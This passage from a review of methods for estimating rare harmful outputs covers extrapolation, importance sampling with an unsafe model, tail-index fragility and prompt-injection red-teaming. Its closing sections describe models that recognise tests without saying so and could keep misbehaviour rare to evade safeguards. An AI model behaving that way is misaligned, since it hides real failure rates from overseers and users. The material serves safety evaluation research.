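Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

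However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is a proxy for harmful help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

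The method gives no confidence interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. A rough calculation suggests that the intervals would be wide. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, the 5.4% forecast for 1 million prompts would become a range of 2% to 11%, and the 29% forecast for 1 billion would become a range of 11% to 50%. These ranges cover only one standard error either way and leave out the uncertainty about where the line starts.

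The tail may not be straight either. The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six. A new kind of prompt can appear anywhere in that range, though Jones and colleagues describe it as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, and the prompts it does contain may give no information about them, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

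Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, so a safety claim based on it would be too optimistic.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Red-teamers find rare failures by searching for prompts that cause them. But finding a failure doesn't tell us how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Importance sampling estimates that probability by making failures more common in the sample by a known amount and then correcting for it.

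Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They draw k answers to a prompt from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and estimate the real model's failure rate as:

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight.

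Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe version does so 20% of the time, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the real model is (100/2,000)/500, or 0.01%. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that precision.

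The savings that Angell and colleagues measured were much smaller, at 10 to 20 times fewer samples, presumably because real weights vary a lot from answer to answer. To keep the two models similar, they adjusted three settings:

- how strongly they suppressed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing
- how far they blended the two models' next-token probabilities
- how many tokens the unsafe version wrote before the real model took over

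They tested the method on five open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but with 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. Estimates from 1,000 answers by the unsafe version mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers.

This comparison is informative for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 but much less so for 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no observed failures, so the remaining reference values for prompts with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be about 60% too high on average.

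#### Uncertainty in the estimate

The estimator is unbiased, so it is right on average over many runs, but it can still be too low in most of them. Suppose half of the real model's 0.01% failure rate comes from a kind of answer that the unsafe version writes only once in 10,000 tries. A run of 500 answers will miss that kind 95% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In most of the other runs, a single such answer will push the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. When a run misses that kind of answer, the usual standard error doesn't reflect the omission, because it is calculated only from the answers that turned up.

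A developer could guard against this by drawing each answer from the real model with probability one half and from the unsafe version otherwise. No weight could then exceed 2. Angell and colleagues instead blend the models at every token, so their weights multiply over the length of an answer and have no such cap. But if we assume nothing about which harms the unsafe version can produce, only the answers drawn from the real model, about 250 in a sample of 500, can reveal the harms that the unsafe version can't produce. No valid method could routinely give an upper limit much below 3/250, or 1.2%, without such an assumption. The estimate of 0.01% is therefore only as trustworthy as the assumption that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model.

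The estimate also inherits the judge's errors, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge, and their method needs the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have.

#### From one prompt to many

Each estimate applies to a single prompt, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was less than 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording of that request.

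They then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, they describe splitting all 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both parts. The test therefore hardly shows how well the method predicts risks from new requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how rare a behaviour is across prompts, without needing the target's weights. The method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. It might find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations at least as bad, find the worst tenth of those, and so on. Four such steps reach a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, with a few hundred responses instead of tens of thousands.

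Eshra and colleagues used it to measure the probability of very long or repetitive responses from ten open models, and of very long ones from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and changing the model that supplied the tokens changed the results. They therefore describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

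### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many continuous distributions, it shows that scores above a high threshold u follow a pattern called the generalised Pareto distribution. Among the scores above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how spread out these scores are, and the tail index ξ describes how quickly they become rarer. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential decline. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme scores are much more common. By fitting a straight line, Jones and colleagues assume that ξ = 0 on their ψ scale instead of estimating ξ.

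A small error in ξ can change a forecast completely. Suppose 5% of scores are above u, and we want to know how many are above u + 10σ:

| Tail index ξ | Scores above u + 10σ, per million |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 206 |
| 0.5 | 1,389 |

Moving ξ from 0 to 0.1 makes the extreme scores about 20 times as common.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether evaluations can measure the tail index ξ accurately enough to be useful. Four open models completed prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and a classifier gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou looked for pairs of models with similar means and similar averages over the worst tenth of their scores (CVaR) but different tail indices. Before the main runs, Zhou set rules for accepting a difference, and three apparent findings failed to meet them.

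In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, a gap of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the gap was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, though a standard test of fit detected no problem. In large samples, the standard error of an estimated index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of scores above the threshold. By this formula, the pilot's gap was only about 1.1 standard errors.

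To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two models at the 5% significance level, each model needs:

N ≥ 15.7 (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For a difference of 0.10 and an index near zero, the formula gives about 1,570 scores above the threshold per model. Getting that many takes more than 30,000 prompts if the threshold is at the 95th percentile. Zhou treats this as a minimum because the study's acceptance rule was stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with 1,570 scores, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

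The second false finding was that all four models had heavy tails, with indices from 0.91 to 1.21. This had to be wrong, because a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a positive tail index in the limit. For one model, raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its worst scores were bunched just below 1. Zhou therefore converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the indices for the logits were between −0.18 and 0, so they no longer indicated heavy tails.

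Zhou compared the logit scores at five thresholds. At one of them, two models differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. But one model's index changed too much at nearby thresholds for this difference to be reliable, so reporting only the favourable threshold would have misled readers.

Only one of the six pairs of models was similar enough in mean and CVaR to compare, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. As Zhou acknowledges, the study therefore doesn't show that tail indices are useless. The checks have also yet to confirm a true difference on real data. But the study does show that the usual confidence interval for ξ is not enough, because it is valid only in large samples, and only if the generalised Pareto distribution fits and the analyst didn't choose the threshold based on the result it gave.

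Severity scores fit extreme value theory particularly poorly because a judge's scale from 1 to 10 has a maximum and most transcripts tie at a few values. Taking logits works for a classifier's probabilities, but no similar conversion would make a judge's whole-number scores continuous. Applying the theory would require a finer measure of risk, such as elicitation probabilities.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

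Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They divide the error in the forecast by Jones and colleagues into three main parts:

- **Noise** from the random positions of the highest scores. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average.
- **Curvature** of the tail. If the tail is heavier than an exponential one, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high.
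- **Missing kinds of prompt**, which can only make the forecast too low.

The last two depend on the model, so training can reduce them. At each training step, Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

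A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one early version, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. A less strict version lets a score rise back towards its original value but penalises any increase beyond it.

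In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

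In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction to both forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic user prompts, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2, though the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

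These results don't provide a confidence interval for the worst case, and training on the forecast could lower the risk score without removing the risk. The score in the password game was the probability that the reply would begin with the password, so the model could have learned to leak it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it came later in the reply, and the trained model never leaked it. A developer who used this kind of training would need such a check for every risk score, with measurements not used in the training.

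Training the method also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts. The method seems most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small evaluations of similar prompts.

### New prompts and recognised tests

All these methods, including the exact binomial bound, apply only to the prompts and conditions of the test, and the most dangerous users will choose different ones. Gray Swan tested how often hidden instructions could hijack Claude Sonnet 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. According to Anthropic's card, 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, and 19.5% of its attempts succeeded.

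A tiny change in the mix of prompts can matter for rare failures. Suppose 1 in 100,000 real prompts is of a kind the test left out, and the model fails on half of them. Those prompts alone cause 5,000 failures per billion prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

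Using real conversations as prompts reduces this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI's simulations with the rates OpenAI later measured in production. The forecasts were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused more of the error than changes in what users asked. But the simulation samples directly from past traffic, so it has the same 3/n limit as any other test.

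A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it recognised 90% of tests and never misbehaved on those, the measured failure rate would be a tenth of the real one. Importance sampling wouldn't correct this, because its weights reproduce the real model's behaviour on the test prompt, including any extra caution the prompt causes. Extrapolation wouldn't correct it either, because it would start from elicitation probabilities that were too low.

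A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic translated the internal activity of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 into text, it found that the model sometimes seemed to think it was being tested but never said so. In another conversation, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user. It behaved well, but the translated activity described the exchange as a graded exercise at several points. Its visible reasoning considered whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test only much later, and briefly.

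The hardest case would be a model that deliberately keeps its misbehavior rare. Anthropic's card covers the ability to intentionally take an action very rarely as one of several capabilities that could help a model evade safeguards. If such a model waited for a cue that appeared in one conversation in a hundred million, its elicitation probability could be practically zero on every test prompt, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from.

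Jones and colleagues suggest also running their forecast on live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability so far would serve as a warning signal. The forecast would then use real prompts, and the developer could update it as those prompts changed. A model that fails only on a rare cue would still give no warning, and its first failure would affect a real user.
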